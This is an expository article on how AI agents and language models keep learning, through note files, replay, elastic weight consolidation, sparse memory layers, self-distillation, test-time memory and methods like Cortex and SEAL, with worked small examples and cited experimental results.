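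A system can't rely on raw records alone, because they grow with every task and eventually need shortening. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the records as evidence and summarising them only when there is good reason to.

### Crowded, missed and outdated notes

Adding more notes can also make results worse. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent with one memory system succeeded 64% of the time after learning from eight examples. After 128 examples, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as with no memory. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that letting the memory store grow without limits harms agents because errors spread through it.

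Zhang and colleagues found that padding a prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the length of the prompt doesn't seem to be the main problem. An added note seems to interfere mainly by reducing the influence of other notes on what the model does next. When a search returns only five notes, a duplicate can also take the place of the one the agent needed.

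Searches also miss relevant notes, especially when the note and the query use different words. A programmer might ask the assistant why invoices show the wrong due day. The note about the date library is relevant, but it mentions neither invoices nor due days. A keyword search would miss it, and a similarity search might rank it below a dozen notes about invoices. Spark is meant to reduce this problem by storing each rule with the question a future agent is likely to ask.

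Some evidence suggests that systems fail to recover much of what they should remember. *MEMPROBE* tested five memory systems by trying to reconstruct facts about a user from what each system had kept. Recovery scores were about 0.6, and lower when the test used top-k retrieval. These scores don't show how much of the loss came from differences in wording. Agents completed nearly all the test's tasks even with no memory, so an assistant can appear helpful without remembering much about its user.

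*REM* (2026), which studies coding agents, argues that whether a past experience helps depends on what the agent is doing when it receives it, and that retrieval is not where the reuse of experience usually fails. For example, a note about how to reproduce a bug is useful at the start of a repair but distracts the agent once it has found the cause.

Even a note that the agent finds at the right time may be out of date. If the team lifts its library ban, the assistant will keep avoiding the library until someone changes the file. If someone adds the new rule without removing the old one, the model has to choose between them. Tablan and colleagues cite AgingBench, a study of how agents deteriorate in use, which lists failure to propagate revised information as one of the causes.

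### The cost of reading

The model has to process its notes again each time it uses them. If an agent keeps a 1,000-token instruction file in its context at every step of a 40-step task, it processes 40,000 tokens of instructions. Providers can avoid some of this work by reusing stored activations for text that hasn't changed, and some newer methods compress whole documents into activations.

The indirect cost can be larger. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents with and without instruction files and found that the files raised the cost per task by over 20% on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, files that the agent had written itself raised the cost per task from $1.30 to $1.51 on one set of tasks. Costs rose largely because the agents followed the instructions, and so explored and tested the code more thoroughly.

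The extra work didn't lead to more solved tasks. Files written by agents lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 2 points on another, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points, and all of these differences could be due to chance. The models dated from 2025, but *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit when it compared no file, a file always in the context, and a set of topic files the agent could fetch when needed.

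A note about the library ban could be useful despite these results, because the benchmarks check whether code works, and code that uses a banned library can still work. Since the agents followed instructions closely, Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for unusual conventions like this one and leaving out general descriptions of the repository.

### What is hard to put into words

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* also examined why agents failed, and found that they generally had enough information about the repository but couldn't write the code correctly. Adding the project's real instruction file, which describes how the code is organised, didn't turn a near miss into a success for either of the two agents tested.

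The simulated bank has a similar limit. One version of the benchmark puts the important policy documents in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to find anything. Even then, the best models solved only about 40% of tasks when the benchmark's creators tested them.

Some knowledge also gets lost when a model writes it down in ordinary language. In one of Zhang and colleagues' puzzle tests, the success rate was 86% when the context held earlier solutions as code, but 66% when it held them as written descriptions. This is a reason to save working code where possible, and *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) proposes storing most of an agent's experience as code. The equivalent for editing a video or calming an angry customer is less clear.

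Better models may benefit more from written skills. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents 100 related tasks in each of five fields and lets them create or revise skill files after feedback on each task. Stronger models benefited more reliably from maintaining these files than weaker ones. This fits the hope that note-taking will improve as models do, but it also suggests that an agent needs considerable ability to write useful notes.

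### Why notes are easy to remove and move

Written notes can be easy to correct. In one of Zhang and colleagues' WebShop memories, a single entry led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought the product. Removing that entry raised the agent's success rate.

*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* warns that large collections of written memories are difficult to check and can contradict themselves. Deleting a note may also leave some of its information behind if the software has already merged the note into a summary. To remove the information fully, the system must track which notes went into which summaries.

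Notes are easy to copy, and the copy can work with a different model. Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up from corrections, and Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, compared with 17.0% when it used its own notes. Sonnet 5's success rate also rose, from 24.8% to 31.4%, when it used the weaker model's notes.

Not all notes transfer this well. Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab, a study in which a model given another model's notes could perform worse than it did with none, because the notes also recorded the other model's habits. Users whose notes are stored in a provider's account also depend on that provider to export them.

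## Why does teaching a trained network something new damage what it already knows?

A neural network keeps all its abilities in the same weights, so training that improves one ability also changes weights that others depend on. If the training includes no check on those other abilities, they can get worse. Written notes are stored separately, so an agent can add one without changing the rest.

### Two lessons in two weights

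The effect already appears in a network with only two weights. Suppose it takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

$$\text{output} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Both weights are 1, and the network has learned that the right answer for the input (1, 1) is 2.

Now someone trains the network on a new example, in which the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The network answers 1. Since x₂ is 0, changing w₂ wouldn't affect this answer, so training doesn't change w₂ and raises w₁ step by step until it reaches 3. The network then gets the new example right, but it answers 4 for the old input (1, 1).

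The network could have learned the new example without forgetting the old one. The weights (3, -1) give 3 for the new input and 2 for the old one, and training on both examples together finds them. As soon as w₁ rises, the output for the old input becomes too high, and that error pushes both weights down. The new example pushes w₁ back up but has no effect on w₂, which keeps falling until it reaches -1. So the network forgot the old example only because it was missing from the new training.

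Training a language model on something new can also damage its safety training, but the damage isn't spread evenly. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) froze different parts of language models during training to see which were responsible. It found that forgetting was concentrated in the weights that set the probability of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. This is probably because probabilities have to add up to one, so training that raises the probability of tokens in the new text lowers the probability of all the others. Repairing these weights afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost.

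### The early experiments

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network 17 sums that involved adding one, such as 4 + 1, and then 17 that involved adding two. After a single round of training on the add-two sums, the network could no longer answer the add-one sums properly. It got worse even at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

They also tested a network on a memory experiment from 1959, in which people learned one list of paired items and then a second list with the same cues. At the point where people still remembered about half of the first list, the network had lost almost all of it. Roger Ratcliff found the same problem in 1990 in networks meant to model how people recognise things they have seen before. Adding units to the networks didn't help.

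Researchers usually describe this as the trade-off between stability and plasticity, which also affects agents with notes. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* credits the idea to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s. A frozen model is perfectly stable but has no plasticity. The two-weight example suggests that the trade-off isn't always necessary, because the weights (3, -1) sacrifice neither. Such weights are hard to find when the old examples are no longer available.

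### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. The training program then minimises a combined error:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here λ sets how much the old examples count.

A little replay can go a long way. Researchers at Apple, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and maths problems. They measured forgetting as the rise in error on the original pre-training data, and found that it closely followed a formula:

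$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

D is the amount of new text, N is the number of weights in the model, and p is the share of old data in the mix. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. More new text causes more forgetting, and a larger model forgets less. Adding old data has the same effect as making the model larger. For maths problems, B is 9,135, so with 1% old data the model forgets as little as one 92 times its size would without any, and the middle term shrinks by a factor of about 28. For Wikipedia articles, 1% old data only halves the middle term, but these articles cause less forgetting to begin with because they resemble the pre-training data.

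This requires the original data, which most developers of open-weight models don't publish. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoided this by having the model generate its own replay data. Before training, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate text without any instructions. During training, they penalised the new model when its predictions on this text differed from the copy's. In the two-weight example, this would mean running the old network on (1, 1) and including its answer in the training.

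Researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on general knowledge tests, but replaying text the model had generated itself almost entirely prevented this. Anyone with the weights can use this method, so the developer's private data may matter less than it first seems.

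But replay can't create room that the model doesn't have. If the two-weight network also had to answer 1 for the input (0, 1), no pair of weights would satisfy all three examples. Marek and colleagues found a similar limit in a model with 6 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Even with replay, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less training could improve its Spanish and keep its English. Developers often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run. The models that fit best on a phone or laptop could therefore have the least room to learn.

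It is also unclear how well replay would work for a large model that learns all the time. Most of Marek and colleagues' experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and taught them one new task. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, Ibrahim and colleagues matched the results of full retraining in models of up to 10 billion weights by replaying some old data and carefully adjusting the learning rate. This is good evidence that replay works for occasional large updates by a developer who has the old data.

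Learning from each day's work is harder because the replay data also has to cover everything the model learned on earlier days. Text that a model generates without instructions will rarely mention one team's ban on a library, so the model could forget the ban even if it keeps its general knowledge. The old lessons could be stored instead, but the store would grow with each lesson, and a company may not be allowed to keep its customers' conversations for this purpose. There is also little theory about what to replay and when. *FOREVER* (2026) points out that most methods use fixed intervals or proportions that don't depend on how the model is learning.

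### Protecting the important weights

Another remedy does without old data during the new training. It works out which weights mattered most for the old task and makes them harder to change. DeepMind's Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called their version elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. It minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(F_1 (w_1 - v_1)^2 + F_2 (w_2 - v_2)^2 + \dots\Big)$$

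The sum in brackets has one term for every weight. In each term, wᵢ is the weight's current value and vᵢ is its value after the old task. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring. Fᵢ is that spring's stiffness, and λ scales the stiffness of all the springs. To estimate Fᵢ, the program measures how strongly the network's predictions on the old task respond to a small change in the weight, squares the result and averages the squares over many examples.

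Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled in a different way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of the same strength on every weight preserved more of them, but then the network couldn't learn the new task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new task and retained the earlier ones. EWC also let one network learn several Atari games in sequence, whereas a network with ordinary training never learned to play more than one.

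EWC doesn't solve the two-weight example. Both weights matter equally for the old answer, so both springs are equally stiff. If the error is half the squared difference from the right answer, then each Fᵢ is 1, and with λ = 1 the weights settle at (2, 1). The network now outputs 3 for the old input and 2 for the new one, so both answers are off by one. Changing λ shifts error from one answer to the other but never produces (3, -1), because the penalty discourages any change in w₂, including the decrease that would repair the old answer.

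To allow for this, the penalty would have to account for how pairs of weights work together. *SLE-FNO* (2026) explains that EWC leaves out these relationships because storing them would take too much memory. The table of relationships for two weights has four numbers, but the table for a model with 4 billion weights would have 16 billion billion.

Each new task also adds springs, so more weights become hard to move. *NORACL* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified network of fixed size, the share of a new task the network can learn falls as a power law in the number of earlier tasks.

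Researchers disagree somewhat about whether EWC is practical for language models. *FOREVER* says that estimating the importance of weights in such models takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and *MSSR* (2026) questions whether the estimates can be reliable across billions of weights. But in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025), Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas of the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology used EWC to train a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights on Lithuanian web pages. Training took about four hours on eight high-end chips for each setting of λ.

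Without the penalty, the model lost much of its ability to do school maths, which web pages seldom contain. With a suitable penalty, it kept its English scores on all seven tests and improved in Lithuanian on five. When the penalty's strength, λ, was extremely large, the model hardly changed. The researchers tried values of λ from zero to a trillion and consider the best choice an open question. They estimated each parameter's importance from a set of English exam questions, so abilities that these questions don't use had no direct protection.

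A model that keeps learning from its users would repeatedly need to get this balance right for abilities nobody has listed. Newer methods may need less tuning. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), for example, claims that limiting the directions in which the weights can move nearly eliminates forgetting in large models.

### Networks that stop learning

Even a network that forgot nothing might gradually lose the ability to learn. Richard Sutton and his colleagues at the University of Alberta call this loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes their best-known experiment, in which they trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, and each test covered only the current task, so forgetting earlier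 ones couldn't lower the score.

The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they typically did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In other experiments, Dohare and colleagues found that many units had stopped responding to almost any input, which leaves less of the network available for learning. Resetting a tiny share of little-used units at each step prevented the decline, so it isn't inevitable in neural networks.

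In 2024, researchers studying plasticity loss considered a systematic study of it in large language models too expensive. Smaller studies have since found the same effect in language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports it in models with 5 million to 314 million weights, with the smaller models deteriorating earlier. *FIRE* (2026) found that the effect gets worse the longer the initial training lasts. Resetting the whole model didn't help, because this also erased everything useful.

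Commercial models are far larger than those in these experiments, and loss of plasticity may set in too late to matter for a model that its developer replaces after a few months. It would matter more for a personal copy that someone wants to keep training for years.

### Knowing what was right

All of these methods assume that the right answer is available during training. In pre-training it always is, because the right answer is the next token in the text. A 1,000-token passage therefore provides about 1,000 separate corrections. In ordinary use, a model might write a 1,000-token answer and get a single thumbs down, which doesn't show which part was wrong or what should have replaced it.

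Usually a language model gets no clear sign of whether its answer was good. If a user closes the window after an answer, they may have found what they needed or given up. A user may also approve of an answer because it is flattering, or correct the model when it was right. A person at work has similar problems but can often tell from a colleague's reaction, or from what happens a week later, that something went badly. A language model would have to judge its answers itself and could then train on its own mistakes.

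The signal is clearest when a program can check the work. A failed test shows that something is wrong with a coding assistant's function, but it doesn't supply the correct function. A correction in plain words, like the library ban, contains more information, but someone has to turn it into examples before training. The simulated bank agent, which only wrote notes, benefited much more from corrections than from being told whether it had succeeded, and a training program would need corrections at least as much.

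### Twenty facts in sequence

One example is rarely enough, either. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how well current methods add single facts to a model one after another. They mostly used the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The facts were invented, and most contradicted what the model already knew. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below -10 °C.

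They trained a new adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next. They compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, described a consequence or contrasted it with common knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable model, wrote the varied examples.

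Some of the new test questions asked the model to state the fact, and others required using it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepted any answer that contained the relevant fact, while strict grading required the right conclusion. Directly after training on repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one. The model could often recite that Zorvathine melts in the cold without concluding that the container would melt. Training on varied examples reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points.

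Training on varied examples helped the model use the fact, even when the examples only asked it to recall or reword the fact and never to apply it. Repeating the statement for eight times as many training steps didn't help. Teaching a model a one-sentence correction therefore takes a lot of work, because someone has to write many versions of it. A firm that wanted to keep its corrections private would need its own model that could write these versions well.

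The model also had to retain the facts through later training. After training on all twenty, it correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen if the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had used varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

The researchers then varied the data for an early fact and for ten later ones separately. What mattered was how they trained the later facts:

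| Data for the early fact | Data for the ten later facts | Questions about the early fact answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | Repeated statements | 9.0% |
| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8% |
| Repeated statement | Varied examples | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

Learning a fact thoroughly therefore didn't protect it. This fits the two-weight example, since the damage comes from later training that does nothing to preserve the earlier lesson. But repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may explain part of the difference.

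A fact the model could no longer use wasn't always gone. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts from the repeated-statement training for which the model now failed every question. Training had originally made the model more likely to produce a sentence stating the fact, and typically 69% of that increase remained. Over two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The original facts may have become hard to reach rather than disappeared, but the researchers didn't show that anyone could recover them.

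The damage went beyond the invented facts. After twenty rounds with varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of maths, general knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. That is a large loss for teaching it twenty sentences, which would fit easily into a notes file.

A careful developer could probably get a better result, because none of the training methods compared replayed the earlier facts, and facts that contradict a model's knowledge may be unusually disruptive. Most of the lessons an assistant learns at work would fit with what it already knows. But it would learn thousands of them in a year, and many would be harder to express than a fact about a metal.

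## Which methods let a model keep learning in its weights?

Several newer methods cause much less forgetting than the training that damaged a model as it learned twenty invented facts. Some limit which weights training can change, some limit how far training can shift the model's answers, and others give the model a small memory that changes as it reads. The main tests are short, ranging from three skills to about a thousand facts, so they don't show how well the methods would work over a year in a job.

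### Changing only a few weights

An adapter such as LoRA only partly protects old knowledge. It leaves the original weights frozen, but the model adds the adapter's output for every input, including questions unrelated to what the adapter was trained on.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, chose the weights more carefully. Their model replaces one ordinary layer with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot holds a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers. For each token, the layer compares the model's current activations with the keys, finds the k closest matches and combines their values:

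$$y = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots + s_k v_k$$

The v's are the values, and the s's are larger for closer matches. Each search in this model used only 32 slots. The process resembles a search through notes, but the values are part of the model's weights and contain no readable text.

Changing every slot that a new fact touches still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each slot a score, using a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

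$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c_i}{C} \, \ln\frac{1001}{b_i + 1}$$

Here cᵢ is how often the new text uses slot i, C is the total for all slots, and bᵢ is how many of 1,000 samples of ordinary web text use slot i. A slot used in all 1,000 samples scores zero, however often the new text uses it. For a slot used in only nine, the logarithm is 4.6. At each training step, the program changed the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and froze everything else.

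The researchers taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. At each step, they trained it on many rewordings of a single fact. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after training on all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% with the sparse method, which taught the new facts just as well. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the sparse method used a different rule for turning errors into weight changes. But the model also forgot less with the sparse method when all three methods used the same rule.

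These tests all measured factual knowledge, which a model can also look up in a document store, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They would like agents to get better at coding this way, but it isn't clear that a skill is concentrated in a few slots the way a trivia fact is. The method also needs a sample of whatever the model should keep. When they scored the slots against trivia questions instead of web text, the model forgot more.

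Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and reports fast learning with little forgetting. Developers might therefore be able to use the method without training a new model from scratch.

Some models already contain another kind of table, which maps each short sequence of tokens to a row of numbers. *Delta N-gram* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same team that changed only this table. By one measure, the model's internal activations shifted by 26% on maths and 15% on code, compared with 64–97% on maths and 35–39% on code for adapters. The shift also didn't grow as the model learned more tasks. Each of those updates required a full training step, and *Delta N-gram* replaces them with writes that need only a forward pass.

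### Learning from the model's own answers

Fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on answers it writes itself. Researchers call this on-policy learning, because the data comes from the model's current behaviour. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) showed that it causes much less forgetting than fine-tuning.

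The researchers trained a version of Qwen with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they fine-tuned some models on example answers and trained others by reinforcement learning, using only a score for success or failure. Reinforcement learning left the language models' older abilities nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning to the same performance on the new task damaged those abilities. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of older abilities.

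A smaller experiment with handwritten digits helps to explain this. A network was shown a digit and had to answer with any digit that was also even or also odd. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives a probability of 60% to "4", 10% to "2" and 30% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning can move the 30% to the even answers in proportion to their current probabilities, which gives about 86% for "4" and 14% for "2". If the training labels were instead "2" for every even digit, which is also correct under the rules, fine-tuning on them would push the probability of "2" towards 100%.

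The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the answers have moved:

$$D(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = \sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y) \, \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers y. In the example, the divergence is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.3 after fine-tuning. Both networks answer correctly, but the fine-tuned one has changed much more than it needed to.

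In the digit experiments, this kind of divergence on the new task explained 93% of the variation in how much the networks forgot, regardless of training method. Swapping old and new in the formula raised the figure to 96%. In language models, the swapped version explained 71%. The measure is useful in practice because developers can compute it without any data from the old tasks.

The distance the weights moved predicted forgetting much less well. Even elastic weight consolidation's measure, which counts changes to important weights more heavily, explained only 58%. This may be why protecting individual weights works less reliably than hoped. Changes in activations explained 55% at most, so the small shifts that *Delta N-gram* reports don't guarantee that the model forgot little.

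Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning reduced forgetting. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as the full method, while training on good and bad answers from elsewhere caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from using the model's own answers. Fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose correct labels that were as close as possible to the network's old answers.

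The researchers don't know why a larger divergence damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models. Reinforcement learning also needs a score, and it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes. It would work for the library ban, because the coding assistant sometimes writes date code without the library and a program can check whether it did. The model would almost never guess an invented fact, such as a metal that melts in the cold, so reinforcement learning would be a poor way to teach it.

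### Using the model as its own teacher

Self-distillation avoids both problems by using an example instead of a score. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher has an expert's answer in its context window, and the student has only the question. The student writes an answer, and the training program adjusts the student so that the probabilities it assigns to each next token move closer to the teacher's.

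To teach the library ban, a firm could put the developer's correction in the teacher's context but not in the student's. After training on enough date problems, the student should write what it would have written with the correction in front of it. In the method's basic form, the error that training reduces is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\ln \frac{p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

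where x is the question, c is the expert's example and the average is over answers y that the student writes. This is the divergence from the digit example, now between the student and the teacher.

The method works only if the teacher is good and doesn't differ too much from the original model. The researchers checked both on a tool-use test with a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen. The model solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them as the teacher, with an example in its context. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found every one valid, so the teacher wasn't just copying the example. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

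One model was then trained on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once training on the next one began. Self-distillation also did better than ordinary fine-tuning at adding facts that were new to the model, taken from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025.

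This is encouraging, because many lessons at work come as a correction or a good example rather than a score. But self-distillation can't teach a model anything it fails to understand from an example in its context. If Steven Byrnes is right that some ideas are too deep for a model to learn from a textbook in its context window, self-distillation can't get them into the weights either.

### Memories that change while the model reads

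Some architectures update part of the model while it reads. An ordinary language model stores activations for every token in its context, which takes more and more memory as the text grows. A test-time training layer instead has a small table of weights, W, that stays the same size. For each token, the layer computes a key, k, and a value, v, then changes W so that it is more likely to produce v the next time it receives k. In the simplest version, the rule is

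$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta \,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The part in brackets is the error, and η sets the step size. This is the same kind of correction as in pre-training, but it happens during use. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to grade anything. Pre-training determines how the layer computes keys and values, and those weights stay fixed.

Suppose W has two numbers, both zero, and each step is just large enough to make the new answer exact. The key (1, 0) arrives with the value 3, and W becomes (3, 0). Then (0, 1) arrives with the value 5, and W becomes (3, 5), which stores both pairs. But if (1, 1) then arrives with the value 2, the output is 8, so the rule lowers each number by 3 and W becomes (0, 2). This corrects the newest answer but makes both earlier ones wrong. The memory can forget just as the larger network around it can, except when its keys barely overlap.

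Google's Titans adds two features to this rule:

$$S_t = \beta S_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

M is the memory, which can be a small neural network, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of its error on the current text. Surprising text produces a large gradient, which changes the memory more. S carries part of this change forward to later text, since the details of a surprising event often come a sentence later. The α term erases a share of the old memory to make room. If α stayed at 0.01, about 37% of an old entry would be left after 100 steps. Titans varies these settings with the text, so it can keep more at some points than at others.

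A lie can be as surprising as real news, so surprise alone is an unreliable sign that something is worth learning. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) studies assistants that learn facts from the people they serve, such as university staff, and recommends a separate check on each claim. Even with this check, the updates lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on facts they weren't meant to change.

Nested Learning, also from Google, extends the idea by updating different parts of the network at different speeds. One block might change every few dozen tokens, another much less often, and the deepest layers hardly at all. An article in *Transformer* compares the problem to the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually. Google's prototype, Hope, beat a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) on tests of language modelling and common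 sense, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. Hope and Titans also did better than some rival designs at finding a detail in a long text.

Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that these results don't solve forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it. The retrieval tests mostly show how well a model handles one long text, not whether it can remember a customer for months. In standard use, the fast-changing memory resets with each new text. A provider could save it after a session and reload it for the same user, but would need to keep a separate memory for each user. The saved memory would also have to remain usable through thousands of sessions, with the same risk of overwriting as in the example with two numbers.

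### Moving a document into trained memory

Other methods use training to keep the benefit a model gets from text in its context after that text is removed. Cartridges, a method from 2025, does this without changing the model's weights. It trains a compact set of stored activations on conversations that a model generates about a document. The model can then load these activations instead of rereading the document. A cartridge is therefore a form of external memory, even though making one requires training.

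*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026), from researchers at ByteDance and Zhejiang University, presents a method for storing a document's contents in a model's weights. The model reads the document, writes questions it might later help answer, and answers them with the document in its context. Training then teaches the model to reproduce those answers, and the activations behind them, without the document. Cortex adds new weights only to the part of each layer that processes each token separately. It freezes all the existing weights, including those it added for earlier lessons.

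Cortex doesn't need a more capable model to supply training examples, because the model writes its own questions and answers. This would help a firm that wants to keep its corrections private. Unlike in self-distillation, the teacher writes the answers once, before training starts, which saves computation but means the student doesn't get corrections on its own mistakes.

The researchers score the result in two ways. The consolidation rate is the share of the document's benefit that remains without the document:

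$$\text{consolidation rate} = \frac{\text{score after update} - \text{score before}}{\text{score with document} - \text{score before}}$$

If a model answers 10% of questions correctly without a document, 90% with it and 80% after the update, the update achieves 70 of the 80 percentage points that the document added, a rate of 87.5%. The retention rate is the share of the model's performance on other tasks that it keeps after the update.

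In the longest test, a version of Qwen with 14 billion weights was taught 50 new facts in sequence. The better version of Cortex had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. The best of the older fact-editing methods had a consolidation rate of 28.5%. Cortex's results were far better than those for the twenty invented facts, but that experiment used a smaller model and no replay.

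Cortex depends on replay too. It keeps its old practice questions and has the model answer them again before each update, so it doesn't have to store the old documents. With replay, the model still answered over 96% of questions about a fact correctly after 25 further updates. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% with the better version and 8.0% with the other, even though the weights for the earlier facts had stayed frozen. Freezing old weights is not enough to protect what they contain, because later updates change the inputs those weights receive and what the model does with their outputs.

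The model gave the updated fact correctly 95.3% of the time, but it got only 49.4% of questions right when it had to combine that fact with others.

Cortex can teach a model to use software as well as recall facts. It was tested with documentation for 15 Python packages, all released between November 2025 and February 2026, on problems whose answers can be checked by running code. After training on all 15 documents together, the Qwen model kept 66–74% of the benefit and 98–99% of its other abilities. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, kept over 90% of the benefit when it learned one package at a time, but only 45–59% when it learned them all together.

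Results for agents were more mixed. In a text-based game about household tasks, Qwen did better after the update than with the written lessons in its context, but lost about 12% of its performance on other tasks. In simulated customer service, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60.3% of cases with no help and 64.7% with written lessons. One version of Cortex raised the 60.3% baseline to 62.0%, and the other lowered it to 56.3%.

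The same tests included faster alternatives. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network to turn a document into an adapter without a new training run. It had a consolidation rate of 95% for single facts, but kept only 24% of the benefit when it had to handle all 50 at once. Locas and δ-Mem, two methods that update a memory as text arrives, preserved almost all of the models' old abilities. But they learned next to nothing from the Python documentation, with consolidation rates between -9% and 11%. A method can avoid forgetting simply because it learns very little, so retention figures are hard to interpret without a measure of learning.

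Each new fact in the longest test added about 740,000 weights. Fifty facts added only 37 million, or about 0.3% of the model, but 10,000 would add 7.4 billion and increase the model's size by half. The list of questions to replay would also grow. Zhang and colleagues suggest periodically merging or removing redundant weights, but leave this for later work. They also note that their method requires experience that can be put into text the model can already use.

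### Models that write their own lessons

Models can do more in their own training than write practice questions. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in June 2025, has a model write its own training data, then trains the model on it. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the model when training on the data improves its performance. For example, a model might list a passage's implications and get a reward if training on the list helped it answer questions about the passage.

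SEAL could give a model something like study skills, but each attempt requires a training run to find out whether the data was any good, and a test to measure the improvement. It also doesn't prevent forgetting by itself.

In the self-editing experiment from November 2026, the model changed its own weights without training. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open-weight model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers to practice maths problems. The model could write programs to change the weights and could run the changed version up to 20 times to test an edit. It then submitted or withdrew the edit.

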